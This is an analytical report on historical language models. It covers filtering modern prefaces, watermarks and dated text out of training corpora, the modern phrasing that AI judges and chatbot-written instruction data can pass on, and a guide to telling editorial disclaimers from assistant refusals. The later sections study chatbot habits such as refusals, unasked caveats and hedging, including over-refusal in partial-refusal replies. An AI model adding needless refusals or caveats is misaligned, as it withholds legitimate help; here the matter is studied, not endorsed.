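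They also discarded fragments with many capitals or symbols, and any paragraph of the Harvard books shorter than 100 characters. They give no counts for these rules, so it is unclear how many stamps the rules caught. The length rule probably helps with watermarks. "Digitized by Google" has 19 characters, so the rule would delete the phrase if it stood alone, but not if the OCR software had attached it to the last paragraph on the page.

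A program can also look for repetition, without needing a list of phrases. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, describe a new version of the Harvard collection that TypewriterLM draws on. Their program compares the top and bottom five lines of each page with those of nearby pages, and deletes a line if at least three near-identical copies occur within five pages. This removed 273 million running heads and footers, about 277 per book. For Project Gutenberg files, *Removing Manually-Generated Boilerplate from Electronic Texts* (2007) also favours searching for lines that recur across files, because fixed patterns have too many exceptions.

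The repetition test should catch a watermark at the foot of every page if the OCR software reads it consistently. The program counts two lines as repeats only if their Jaccard similarity, computed on five-character rather than five-word sequences, is at least 0.85. "Digitized by Google" and the common misreading "Digitized by VjOOQIC" have a similarity of only about 0.41. If the misreadings vary from page to page, many will stay in the text.

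Zittrain and colleagues trained a small model to classify each line of the original Harvard release by type, using examples labeled by a larger language model. It received only the line, its position on the page and the page's position in the volume. They expected a weak signal and planned to combine it with other rules. The classifier would be of little use against editorial prose, since a line like "the author wrote these pages in great haste" could come from a preface written in 1860 or 1960.

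### Pages and sections

It usually takes at least a page of text to recognise a preface. *Mapping Mutable Genres in Structurally Complex Volumes* (2013) reports that bookplates, indexes, publishers' advertisements and similar matter make up 10 percent or more of the text in many library volumes. It also explains that simple layout rules fail because book design changed a great deal over the centuries, and because OCR sometimes garbles the particular line a rule depends on.

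Lowry-Duda and colleagues trained a classifier to label each page as main text or endmatter, their term for everything at the front and back of a book, including title pages, forewords, glossaries and indexes. Pages before the first one labeled main text are treated as front matter, and pages after the last one as back matter. The training examples came from a language model because the team could not collect good annotations for all of the roughly 250 languages in the collection.

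The classifier is 97 percent accurate, but under the rule for finding the boundary, one error can misplace many pages. If a book has a thirty-page introduction and the classifier has an independent 97 percent chance of labelling each page correctly, the chance that it gets all thirty right is 0.97³⁰, or about 40 percent. Otherwise, the front matter ends at the first mistake and the rest of the introduction counts as main text. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this is a rough estimate. Lowry-Duda and colleagues find that errors more often put endmatter into the main text than the reverse. One common cause is a handwritten shelf mark that OCR has misread.

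On average, the program labels about 14 pages per book as endmatter, and about 41 percent of those are blank. Only about five of the pages it labels at the front have any text. That is enough for a title page, a dedication and a list of contents, so the program probably leaves many long introductions in the main text.

The classifier also does not use dates. An author's preface from 1850 and an editor's from 1920 are both front matter, while the sidenotes in Steele's edition of the medieval arithmetics are on pages of main text. Lowry-Duda and colleagues label the endmatter instead of deleting it, so a model builder with a reliable date for each edition could remove the front matter from modern reissues and keep it in first editions.

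Few tools are designed specifically to detect editorial prose. PleIAs' *Segmentext*, a 278M-parameter model trained on 3,500 hand-annotated examples, divides raw text into titles, tables, bibliographies and other parts. Its "paratext" class covers headers, page numbers and similar items. The model has no class for a later editor's preface and would presumably label one as ordinary text.

A model on Hugging Face has a more promising name, editorial-detection. LLMDH, a community interested in language models for the digital humanities, published it and lists it as a token classifier with 0.3B parameters, last updated in July 2024. A token classifier labels every token separately, so in principle it could mark exactly where a note begins and ends. But "editorial" may refer to document layout, as it does when PleIAs uses "editorial structure" for a model of the same type and nearly the same size.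 Testing editorial-detection on books whose later prefaces are already known would help show whether it is suitable for a historical corpus.

### The Wieszcz-XIX audit

Kocur ran the most thorough published check of whole documents, for the Polish models. The check covered 298,102 documents after the line cleaning, and those that failed were excluded from the training data.

The audit searched for modern words, publishers' and scanners' phrases, and years after 1918 in Polish date phrases such as "r. 1936". Kocur first compared the candidate words with period uses, and dropped more than he added. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the 1914 press. The Polish words for tank, airfield and aeroplane were all in use by 1918, and newspapers of 1917 and 1918 discussed Bolsheviks and soviets. The phrase "Polish People's Republic" appeared in political agitation of 1905 to 1907, decades before the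 communist state of that name. The remaining list included "Hitler", "Gestapo", "kolkhoz" and "microfilm".

Spelling served as supporting evidence. Rules issued in 1918 made *-cja* the standard ending in place of *-cya*, and in confirmed late documents 88 to 100 percent of the relevant words ended in *-cja*. But many periodicals had used *-cja* long before 1918, so no document was excluded on spelling alone.

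| Evidence | Further condition | Documents excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong markers, such as "Hitler" or "Gestapo" | None | 450 |
| Publishers' wording, such as "copyright" or an ISBN | None | 900 |
| Noisy markers, such as "internet", "komputer" or a web address | At least 50% *-cja* | 1,532 |
| Years after 1918 in date phrases | Two years and at least 80% *-cja*, or three years and at least 20% | 525 |
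| Wolne Lektury's classification by epoch, with some checks by hand | None | 277 |
| Scan from a modern lending collection | None | 13 |
| Near-duplicate of another document | None | 418 |
| Reading by hand | None | 33 |

Some documents have more than one reason, so the column adds up to more than the total of 3,733 documents. Those documents made up 2.47 percent of the bytes, or an estimated 171 million tokens.

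After the exclusions, the number of documents containing "digitized by" had fallen from 38 to zero, "copyright" from 641 to zero, and "Hitler" from 331 to zero. Because a single occurrence was enough to exclude a document, these zeros confirm that the program followed its rules but are little evidence about later text that lacks the listed words. The date phrases are more informative because some were allowed to remain. Phrases for each decade from the 1920s to the 1950s fell by between 46 and 72 percent. From reading examples, Kocur attributes the remaining phrases to OCR errors and to period texts about the future, such as a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968.

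Web addresses remained in 3,021 documents, about 1 percent of the corpus. Kocur describes them as repository watermarks on genuine period pages. The line cleaning should have removed them but evidently missed some, perhaps because OCR had joined them to other text. Keeping these documents seems reasonable, since excluding them would have removed thousands of period texts because of a few words in each. As a result, "http" appeared at least 6,000 times in training, over the models' two passes through the corpus.

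Kocur also looked for mistakes the rules had missed and found 32 empty files and one late document, a pamphlet on negotiations in the spring of 1920. The pamphlet contained two late dates, but the rule for two dates required a *-cja* share of 80 percent, and the pamphlet's share was 68 percent.

The later text known to remain makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the corpus's bytes. The lower figure covers the 90 documents from Wolne Lektury that are certainly too late. For the upper figure, Kocur counted 1,116 documents: every translation in that library whose translator lived past 1918, and every untranslated work whose author did. Many of them may well date from before 1918. But both figures cover only Wolne Lektury, which supplies 0.7 percent of the corpus. The Internet Archive scans that make up the rest have no comparable estimate, so 0.38 percent is not an upper limit for the whole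 corpus.

A test of the finished model gives some reassurance about the scans. The filter could have produced the 3.1-bit gap between later and period words, because the audit had searched for the later words in that test. Kocur therefore repeated the test with 14 words that the audit had never used, including those for penicillin, helicopter and supermarket. The largest model's gap was 3.11 bits per byte, compared with 3.06 for the original list. This suggests that the corpus contains little later text about such things, although later text such as an editor's preface to a novel might never mention any of them.

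### GPT-1900, talkie and the problem of dilution

The filter for GPT-1900 also accepts or rejects whole documents, and mainly targets later physics. It rejects a document on any of three grounds:

1. The document contains an unmistakably later term, such as "photon", "spacetime" or "transistor".
2. It refers explicitly to years after 1900 at least five times.
3. It contains three or more ambiguous terms together, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation".

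The third rule requires several terms because each has older uses. In 1890, a biologist could write about nuclear division, and a lawyer about the quantum of damages.

Literary editors seldom use words like "photon", so the rule about years is the one most likely to catch a modern preface. Consider a made-up file of 100,000 words, containing an 1880 novel and a 1965 preface of 600 words, or 0.6 percent of the text. The preface mentions four post-1900 years, but the rule requires five to reject a file, so this one passes.

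Lowering the limit would create another problem, because it would reject more clean books. Suppose OCR turns an old year into one after 1900 about once every 50,000 words. A 100,000-word book would then contain two such errors on average. If the errors occur independently, a rule that rejected every file with even one late year would reject about 86 percent of clean books of this length, while the rule of five would reject about 5 percent.

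talkie's makers took a more statistical approach. Levine and colleagues built a classifier that judges whether a document is anachronistic from its n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive words. This has an advantage over a list of words, because a phrase can be recent even when each word in it is old. They give no threshold or error rate for the classifier, and they say openly that it was not perfect. Besides the Roosevelt presidency, the 13B model knows some details of the Second World War and its aftermath, including the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues list editorial introductions and footnotes among the possible causes of leakage, along with misdated documents, but they have not traced these facts to either. They are working on more advanced classifiers.

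Dilution could affect this kind of filter too. Suppose a classifier scores modern prose 0.9 and Victorian prose 0.05, and averages the scores over the whole file. The made-up novel with its preface would score 0.055, close to the 0.05 of a clean copy, although the preface alone would score 0.9. It is not known whether talkie's classifier averages scores this way.

Testing smaller pieces would help. If the builder cut the same file into 1,000-word pieces, the first piece would contain all four late years, and the preface would make up 60 percent of it. The builder could delete that piece and keep the other 99. Testing more pieces would produce more false alarms, but each would remove 1,000 words instead of a whole book.

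Dilution does not affect a rule that acts on a single marker, like Kocur's rule for "copyright". If the 1965 preface ended with a copyright notice, that rule would reject the file however long the novel was, discarding 99,400 words of period text to remove 600.

### Why a content warning gets through

The hardest text to filter is a warning with no late dates or modern nouns. A made-up example is "This book reflects the attitudes of its time. The publisher does not share the opinions expressed in it, and readers may find some passages offensive." All the words in this example were in use before 1900.

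None of the vocabulary filters would remove the warning. It consists entirely of words made of letters, so it passes the Polish line test, and it is longer than TypewriterLM's minimum of 100 characters. It contains no web address, stamp or price, none of the words in the Polish audit, and nothing from GPT-1900's lists. An n-gram classifier has a better chance, because "reflects the attitudes of its time" sounds recent as a phrase. But the warning's 25 words are only 0.025 percent of a 100,000-word file, so they would have almost no effect on an average across the file.

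A modern phrase made of ordinary words can be hard to detect. In Kocur's measurements, the largest Polish model used 8.17 bits per byte for "NKWD", the Soviet secret police, but only 0.73 for the Polish phrase meaning "Second World War", because "second", "world" and "war" were all common words in 1900. Kocur's audit therefore searched for the whole phrase. A builder could also search for "attitudes of its time" or "modern readers" as whole phrases, but would first have to check whether writers of the period used them, since a Victorian critic could easily have written about modern readers of Chaucer.

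Searching for repeated text is another way to find warnings that a publisher reuses. Lowry-Duda and colleagues label clusters of duplicate paragraphs across the whole Harvard collection, without deleting them. In a corpus that included recent reissues, the same method could group copies of a stock disclaimer from dozens of unrelated books, so a person could read one copy and decide what to do with them all. It would not find a warning written for a single book. Nobody has yet reported using the method to find warnings.

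### The cost of cutting too much

Stricter filters remove more added text, but they also remove more of the period's own writing. Deleting all front matter, for example, would remove Wordsworth's preface to *Lyrical Ballads*, one of the best-known statements about poetry in English. Authors also used prefaces to address their readers directly and to answer critics, so a historian interested in the opinions of a period may find a novel's preface more useful than the novel.

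Copyright notices are also often original to the period. American publishers of the late nineteenth century routinely printed lines such as "Copyright, 1899, by" followed by a name. Excluding every document with the word "copyright" removed at most 641 documents from the Polish corpus, but the same rule would remove a large part of American publications from an English corpus. Some of the 641 may also have been period books, for example from publishers serving Polish emigrants in the United States. The title-page prices and addresses that Luo and colleagues removed were mostly period text as well, and their minimum paragraph length probably deleted a good deal of dialogue from novels, because a reply is often a short paragraph.

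Line filters damage tables the most. Kocur's test for letters dropped lines containing 52 percent of all the digits in the text, so price lists, timetables and dated records are less complete in the corpus than they were in print. Those lines also contained 47 percent of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. Some of these numbers would have been quantities or OCR errors, but others were probably real dates, and losing them made it harder for the later audit to identify late documents.

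Other programs also mishandle tables. Lowry-Duda and colleagues delete short lines of digits near the top or bottom of a page, assuming they are page numbers. In *The American ready reckoner*, which has a multiplication table on almost every page, their program removed 8.7 supposed page numbers per page. Their endmatter classifier also labelled nearly all of a Dutch digest of court decisions as endmatter, because the book is one long table that OCR had transcribed badly. The digest is the only volume missing from the new version of the collection.

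Rules about dates can remove genuine texts about the future. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888) is set in the year 2000, so GPT-1900's rule of five could well reject it. Kocur avoided losing some genuine texts by setting aside for review 249 documents that had three or more late dates but mostly old spelling. He kept them all because the late dates were usually OCR errors. In one encyclopedia, for instance, 1289 had become 1989.

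Even a test meant only to identify the language can discard useful text. Kocur required common Polish function words to make up at least 3 percent of a document. A minimum of 5 percent would have removed 373 files, including that same encyclopedia, which he considers the densest available source of what a nineteenth-century Pole knew.

Constantin accepted a heavier loss to protect the 1900 cutoff of a hobby model. He left out every document he could not date, even if the text was good. He could date only about 5,300 Project Gutenberg books with certainty. This rule guards against misdated documents, but it does not remove a modern preface from a book whose year is known.

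Builders can make such losses easier to reverse. Kocur published the lists of excluded documents along with the rules, so someone with a different purpose can put documents back. The labels on the Harvard pages similarly let users choose whether to include front matter. The Polish line cleaning is harder to undo, because it took place as the files were downloaded and the published corpus contains only the cleaned text. To recover the missing tables, someone would have to change the rule and download the scans' text again.

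## Modern wording introduced by instruction data and AI judges

Modern wording could still enter a historical model during post-training, even if its builder removed every later preface and watermark from the corpus. Most makers of conversational historical models use a present-day chatbot somewhere in this step. A chatbot that writes the answers a model learns from influences the model's wording far more directly than one that only writes questions or rates the model's replies.

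### How talkie learned to hold a conversation

Levine and colleagues decided against using ready-made instruction data for talkie-1930 because they expected it to bring in later knowledge, a later style and modern ideas of how a chat assistant should behave. Instead, they trained the model in three stages of their own.

In the first stage, talkie learned from pairs of requests and answers that the team generated from old books with a regular structure. These included cookbooks, letter-writing manuals, dictionaries, encyclopedias, collections of poems and fables, and etiquette manuals such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859). A dictionary entry, for example, is easy to turn into a question about a word, with the definition as its answer.

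The second stage was meant to make talkie better at following instructions. The team generated prompts for summarising documents, answering questions and continuing conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained talkie to make the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. On a separate set of test prompts, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Because Claude's judgments also guided the training, part of the increase may reflect its own preferences. The ratings also don't measure whether the replies sound modern.

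In the third stage, the team fine-tuned talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6 to fix remaining flaws. They generated many conversations and kept only the better ones, a method called rejection sampling. Levine and colleagues do not specify whether talkie learned to predict both sides of these conversations or only its own. If it learned both, it was trained directly on Claude's sentences. Even if it learned only its own side, with Claude's as context, it could still have repeated a phrase from Claude in a reply that then became training data.

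Short descriptions of the model can hide this last stage. Levine and colleagues say the conversational version does not rely on "modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data". This is fair if it refers to existing transcripts, but the third stage used new transcripts in which one of the two speakers was a modern chatbot. The notes in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* mention the period reference works and the AI judge but leave out the Claude Opus conversations. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the base model is "vegan", his word for models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text. He considers the chat version less pure because modern models helped tune it.

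Levine and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". Their example is an earlier 7B version, which came out of reinforcement learning "speaking in listicles". They do not report the same habit in the 13B version. They hope eventually to use their own historical base models as judges, which would remove the modern chatbot from the second stage.

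### How a judge changes style without supplying a sentence

Claude, as the judge, could have led talkie to write more lists just by preferring them. The model could already produce lists, because authors before 1931 wrote them too, and talkie's cookbooks and reference works must have been full of them. Suppose talkie answers a question about keeping hens once with a paragraph and once with five numbered points. If the judge prefers the points, training makes such replies more likely. In the online form of DPO that talkie's makers used, the model keeps writing new replies as it changes, so the next round contains more lists for the judge to prefer, all written by talkie itself.

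Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose replies with and without lists are otherwise equally good, and the judge chooses the list with probability *q* when it sees one of each. In theory, if DPO runs until it can improve no further, the odds of a list become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where β is a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour. If 5 percent of replies start out as lists, *q* is 0.6 and β is 0.1, then the share of lists rises to about 75 percent. With β at 1, it rises only to about 7 percent. These numbers are made up, and real training usually stops well short of the theoretical end point, but they show how a judge that picks lists only slightly more often than not could produce a model that writes them most of the time.

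The same process could teach a model to hedge. Suppose a tuned model ends many answers with "upon this question opinions differ". The phrase might not appear in the instruction data, because the model wrote it during training and the judge only rated the reply. Its absence would therefore not rule out post-training as the source. To check, the developers could count how often such phrases occur in the saved replies that the judge preferred and in those it rejected.

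An AI judge can only choose among replies that the model writes. A model that has never seen the phrase "as an AI language model" is very unlikely to write it by chance, so the judge would have no reply containing it to reward. If a historical model did produce the phrase, it more likely came from modern text in the model's instruction data or corpus.

Developers use judges partly because some goals are hard to specify. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that people can often easily judge an objective that they could not write down as an exact formula. Makers of a historical model therefore don't have to define a good answer, but they may never decide whether lists or hedges should count in a reply's favour.

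Some evidence suggests that tuning did not make talkie's prose more modern overall. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write as people in particular settings between 1831 and 1930. They trained one classifier to estimate when a text was written and another to distinguish real period text from model-generated text, then compared the models' scores with those of real passages. On a scale of 0 to 100, talkie's score for matching the intended date rose from 54.4 before tuning to 87.7 after, while its authenticity score hardly changed (32.6 before and 32.1 after).

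Dating may well have improved because the tuned version better follows the instruction to write for a particular year. The authenticity score was low before tuning, so the classifier could already recognise the base model's prose easily and may not have registered a further change. The classifier was also trained on machine-written paraphrases, insertions and continuations, which are not especially likely to contain refusals or offers of help.

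Underwood and colleagues also measured how often each version gave its highest probability to a real period answer rather than to wrong or anachronistic alternatives. On questions with missing phrases or sentences, the share fell only slightly, from 39.5 percent for the base model to 37.4 percent after tuning. For longer passages with a set subject or form, it fell from 24.9 to 23.8 percent. So talkie's preference for period wording largely survived. But the test only measures the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, so it could miss changes in the replies the model writes itself, such as a new tendency to end with a caveat.

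### Answers written by modern models

GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox learned from modern prose much more directly. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900's instruction data consists of answers that modern language models wrote freely. From these answers, the model also learns how a chatbot opens, organizes and ends a reply. Here, a search of the instruction data has a good chance of finding a suspicious phrase or something close to it.

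Trip Venturella, who made Mr. Chatterbox, first tried to avoid training it on AI-generated conversations. According to Willison, he began with plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, which did not provide enough pairs, and then extracted dialogue from the Victorian books, with poor results. He then had Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini generate conversations, which worked. Willison thinks this dilutes the original claim that the model had "no training inputs from after 1899".

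One version of GPT-1900 uses a filtered selection of 32,489 conversation pairs. According to the model's page, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the filter removed strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments". The last phrase could refer to modern moralising that doesn't suit 1900, which would mean that the generated answers contained some. It could also refer to attitudes of 1900 that readers now find unacceptable, which is plausible given the word "Safe" in the name. In that case, the filter removed the kind of judgment a historian would want to study.

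Under either reading, the filter could itself introduce a modern trait by removing opinions. People in 1900 argued fiercely about tariffs, empire and votes for women, but a model trained only on neutral answers may learn to be neutral about everything. This hardly matters if the version is used as intended, as a starting point for models that reason about physics, but it would matter for questions about politics.

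### TypewriterLM's restricted answers

Luo and colleagues wanted TypewriterLM's answers to stay close to period sources in wording, style and meaning. They therefore built each answer from a passage written before 1913 and rejected any answer that used other words. A program accepts an answer *y* based on a passage *p* only if

$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

Here *V*(*p*) is the set of words in the passage, and *A* is a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou", along with auxiliary verbs, conjunctions and pronouns. Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. The program mostly requires exact matches, but allows some changes of word form and OCR damage such as split or fused words.

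If the passage is "The engine converts heat into motion", the rule would accept "It is the engine which converts heat into motion", since the added words are all function words. It would reject "The engine transforms energy" because neither "transforms" nor "energy" is in the passage, even though both existed before 1913.

Luo and colleagues made two sets of instruction data under this rule and used each to tune a separate version of TypewriterLM.

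| | History-LIMA | History-SelfInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,030 | 287,860 |
| Source of the instructions | Claude Opus for 1,000 of the pairs, with human review | TypewriterLM's base model, after further training on those 1,000 pairs |
| Selection | An AI judge ranked answers for quality and for making sense on their own | An AI judge kept coherent pairs |
| Passes in training | 15 | 1 |

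The other 30 examples in the smaller set are conversations with several turns. Half come from catechisms and literary dialogues by authors such as Lucian and Dickens. The rest come from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the answers copied word for word.

Modern models therefore still contributed to both sets. Claude Opus wrote most of the smaller set's instructions, and the generator that wrote the larger set's instructions was trained on them. This probably affects the answers only a little, since Claude wrote its instructions to fit existing answers. The AI judge could have a larger effect, because if it rated tidy, even-handed answers higher, the training data would contain more of them, though all would satisfy the word rule. But Luo and colleagues used the judge only to select data, so unlike talkie's judge, it could not keep reinforcing a habit as the model changed.

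The rule also restricts only the choice of words, not their order, so it is a strong barrier to modern vocabulary but a weaker one to modern phrasing. Luo and colleagues do not specify what wrote the answers from the passages. If a modern language model did, the sentences could have a modern structure despite their old vocabulary. For example, if a book review from 1890 contained the words "book", "reflects", "attitudes" and "time", the rule would allow "This book reflects the attitudes of its time", provided that "of" and "its" are on the list of function words. A refusal such as "I cannot do that" could pass with any passage, because it consists almost entirely of function words.

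It does not seem to have made the model much less useful than GPT-1900. GPT-4o-mini compared the two models' answers to 376 general prompts and preferred TypewriterLM's 46.5 percent of the time with the smaller instruction set and 42.0 percent with the larger. On a separate test of exact instructions, neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900. However, TypewriterLM might have been expected to win, since it has more than twice as many parameters. The AI judge also complicates the comparison, because GPT-4o-mini may prefer GPT-1900's answers partly because GPT-1900 learned them from modern chatbots.

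Luo and colleagues kept the first set small partly to limit how far tuning moved the model from its historical training, but the results suggest that it moved the model further than the larger set did. On descriptions of events before the cutoff, the base model scored 1.235 bits per byte, the version tuned on the larger set scored 1.227, and the version tuned on the smaller set scored 1.958. Fifteen passes over the same thousand examples may have been too many. The result shows that a small set of carefully chosen examples can change a model considerably, but not that the model became more modern, because its predictions of later events also got worse, from 1.604 to 2.540.

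Future releases could introduce modern wording deliberately. Luo and colleagues plan to add safety warnings and guardrails because a model that reflects the views of 1913 may produce offensive content. A warning on the download page would not affect the model's replies, but training the model to decline certain requests would give it a chatbot's refusals. Researchers would then need access to a version without them.

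### The habits a modern assistant could pass on

Claims about what a historical model might learn from a chatbot are mostly predictions so far. RLHF Book describes how post-training gave modern models a direct, conversational style with formatted text. Its sample reply opens with "Absolutely" and moves directly to a numbered outline. Refusals, caveats and offers of help are also common in these models' replies. These habits mostly concern how the model deals with the person asking, whereas an editor's note is usually about a book. The examples in the table are made up.

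| Expected trait | Example | Reported in a historical model? |
|---|---|---|
| First-person refusal | "I cannot assist with that request." | No known report |
| Safety caveat | "Consult a physician before trying this remedy." | No known report |
| Balanced framing | "There are good arguments on both sides." | One possible case, in talkie |
| Offer of help | "Shall I explain any of these points further?" | No known report |
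| Lists | Five numbered points in reply to a simple question | Yes, in the 7B version of talkie |

The possible case of balanced framing is talkie's answer when asked whether a second world war was coming. The Decoder reports that the answer was no, because the nations had had enough of war, but that it also included a warning of "smouldering animosities" and a list of places where fighting might start. It ended with the claim that peace depended on a "multitude of factors, none of which can safely be neglected". Hedging like this might well come from a chatbot, but it might also appear in a newspaper editorial of 1930, so without the base model's answers to the same question, there is no good reason to attribute it to Claude.

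talkie has also failed to refuse when a modern chatbot might have. Willison asked it for an SVG, a picture written as computer code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. talkie replied that one "was generated in 1860" and described how the bird sat on the saddle. It had evidently learned to give an answer of some kind, but not to admit that it didn't understand the request. This is only one reply, so it is weak evidence about how often talkie refuses.

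Refusals can also come from software around the model. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict whether it would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Compared with the GPT-5.5 group, those who talked to talkie became less inclined to see the past as more moral than the present. For such experiments, Yakura and colleagues require the cutoff to hold in the whole system participants use, not only in the base model. They used talkie through a moderated interface, which could block a reply or add its own refusal. If talkie refuses a request on a website, it is therefore worth repeating the request with the published model, outside that interface, before attributing the refusal to talkie's corpus or post-training.

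## Telling an editorial disclaimer from an assistant's refusal

Suppose someone asks a tuned model with a 1913 cutoff for a comic song of 1890, and the reply begins "This song contains language that readers may find offensive." The sentence may come from a publisher's disclaimer in a modern songbook in the corpus, or the model may have picked up the caution from a chatbot in post-training. In an assistant-style refusal, the model declines or qualifies a request in its own voice, as a modern chatbot would. Four features can help a reader tell a refusal from an editorial disclaimer: grammatical person, position, register, and how the material is treated.

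### Person

Publishers usually write about the book in the third person. Neither Wilder's warning on Kant nor Vintage's note on Woolf contains an "I".

Chatbots mostly refuse in the first person. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 modern models. The models declined in writing 77 percent of the time, and 90 percent of those refusals were explicit, directly negating the requested action, as in "I can't help with that". Li and colleagues did not count pronouns, but nearly all their examples of explicit refusals contain "I".

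The words "I" and "you" alone are weak evidence of a refusal, though. "Reader, I married him", from Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre* (1847), has a first-person speaker who addresses the reader directly. The Project Gutenberg licence and Google's front notice also address the reader directly, but neither answers a request that one person has just made, as a refusal does. The licence sets out what a whole class of people may do. The "that" in "I can't help with that" depends on an earlier request, so it is a better sign of a refusal than the "I".

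Some refusals also use neither pronoun. Li and colleagues have a category for general moral principles, with examples such as "All people are equal in dignity." A reply consisting only of this sentence would closely resemble a publisher's note in grammatical person.

### Position

Editorial disclaimers usually appear in a book's front matter, and sometimes at the back. Lowry-Duda and colleagues classify only 3.55 percent of the pages in the Harvard collection as front or back matter, including blank pages. If a base model produces a disclaimer directly after a title page, these pages are a likely source. The same disclaimer in the middle of a chapter would be harder to explain.

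A refusal usually comes at the start of a reply. In the study by Li and colleagues, on average only 3 percent of refusals had a substantial explanation before declining the request. Chatbots also tend to open with a remark about the task when they comply. When Underwood and colleagues asked GPT-4o to continue passages from old books, they told it to leave out remarks such as "here is the continuation".

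Position is less useful for separating later additions from a book's original parts, since an author's 1850 preface and an editor's 1990 preface both come before the first chapter. *Removing Manually-Generated Boilerplate from Electronic Texts* describes an early program, GutenMark, that looked for a heading such as "Chapter I" and treated everything before it as prefatory matter, whoever had written it. The usefulness of position also depends on the kind of model. A base model doesn't write replies, so only position within a document is informative. With a chat model, a memorized disclaimer and a new refusal could both appear at the start of the reply.

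### Register

An editorial disclaimer and an assistant's refusal should differ in register, the variety of language people use in a particular kind of situation. The linguist Douglas Biber studied register by counting grammatical features and finding which tend to occur together. *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019), which reviews this work, reports that formality separates personal writing, such as letters and diaries, from published fiction and essays. A disclaimer should therefore resemble published prose, with legal, bibliographic or scholarly wording, while a refusal should be closer to conversation.

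The legal wording of the Project Gutenberg licence and Pan Macmillan's concern for the original text in its note on *Gone with the Wind* both fit this. By contrast, 55 percent of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected included an offer to help with something else or change the subject. Publishers don't normally make such offers when they warn readers about a novel.

Apologies used to be an even clearer sign of a refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the share had fallen to between 0 and 4 percent. A search for "I'm sorry" would find most of the older refusals and miss nearly all the recent ones. This could matter for historical models, whose makers used chatbots of different ages. Mr. Chatterbox learned from conversations generated by Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so an apologetic refusal would be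 more plausible there than in talkie, whose makers used Claude models from 2026. This is a guess, since nobody has reported a refusal from either model.

The register test also overlaps with the test of person. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) lists first-person and second-person pronouns among the features in Biber's method. A reader who counts "I" and "you" as evidence of person, and a conversational register as further evidence, is partly counting the same words twice.

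Tuned chatbots can also be formal. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study that compared 500-word continuations by people and language models on 66 of Biber's linguistic features. The tuned models used nominalizations (nouns such as "representation", made from verbs or adjectives) 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. Untuned Llama models came closer to human writing. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which covers English and Czech, also reports that base models generally match the style of a genre better than tuned ones. Post-training therefore changes a modern model's style measurably, but part of that change would make a reply sound more like a scholarly preface.

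Counts of words like "I" also mean little in short passages. In a 25-word warning, a single "I" gives a rate of 40 per thousand words, and without it the rate is zero. A change of register within a book is not a reliable sign either, because many volumes mix several kinds of writing. *Mapping Mutable Genres in Structurally Complex Volumes* gives the example of an author's collected works, which may contain poems, plays, personal letters and essays.

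### What the passage does

An editorial disclaimer precedes the text, while a refusal replaces the text that someone requested. Pan Macmillan's readers, for example, get the whole novel after the warning.

Li and colleagues make this distinction before considering any wording, by checking whether a reply delivers what the user asked for. They do this because some replies start with a refusal and then comply, while others start by agreeing and then don't comply. Two people who classified 100 replies this way agreed on every one. This is probably the most reliable of the four tests.

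Telling a disclaimer from a refusal still requires some care. In 39 percent of the refusals, the model supplied other useful material, such as safety advice in place of dangerous instructions, so the text that follows a refusal may not be what the user wanted. Other replies contain the requested text along with a caution about it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a reply a "partial refusal" if it complies but adds ethical considerations or a disclaimer. A caution at the start of such a reply serves the same purpose as an editor's note.

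A reader needs both the request and the reply to apply the test. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines a refusal in terms of the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's output. A published screenshot often shows only the model's output.

A base model has no request to refuse. If one printed "I cannot fulfill this request" and then went straight on to the first chapter of a novel, it would only be reproducing the wording of a refusal. If the model had no post-training, that wording must have come from the corpus.

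| Feature | Editorial disclaimer | Assistant-style refusal | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The publisher, the editors, "this edition" | "I", sometimes "As an AI" | Editors who write a preface as "I" |
| Person addressed | "Readers", parents, the public | "You", the person who made the request | The Project Gutenberg licence |
| Position | Front or back matter | Opening of a reply | A disclaimer that a chat model has memorized |
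| Register | Legal, bibliographic or scholarly | Direct and conversational, often with an offer | Formal prose by a tuned chatbot |
| Subject | A book, its language or its period | The request | A caution about a text the user asked for |
| Effect | The text follows | The requested text is missing | Editions with passages removed |

### Five short passages

Two of the passages below are real, and the other three are constructed.

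| Passage | Origin | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| "it can produce outputs that will be offensive to users" | Real, from the page on which Levine and colleagues introduce talkie | Editorial disclaimer |
| "I can't help with that." | Real, an example of a bare refusal given by Li and colleagues | Assistant-style refusal |
| "The editors have kept the author's names for native peoples, which are no longer in use." | Constructed | Editorial disclaimer |
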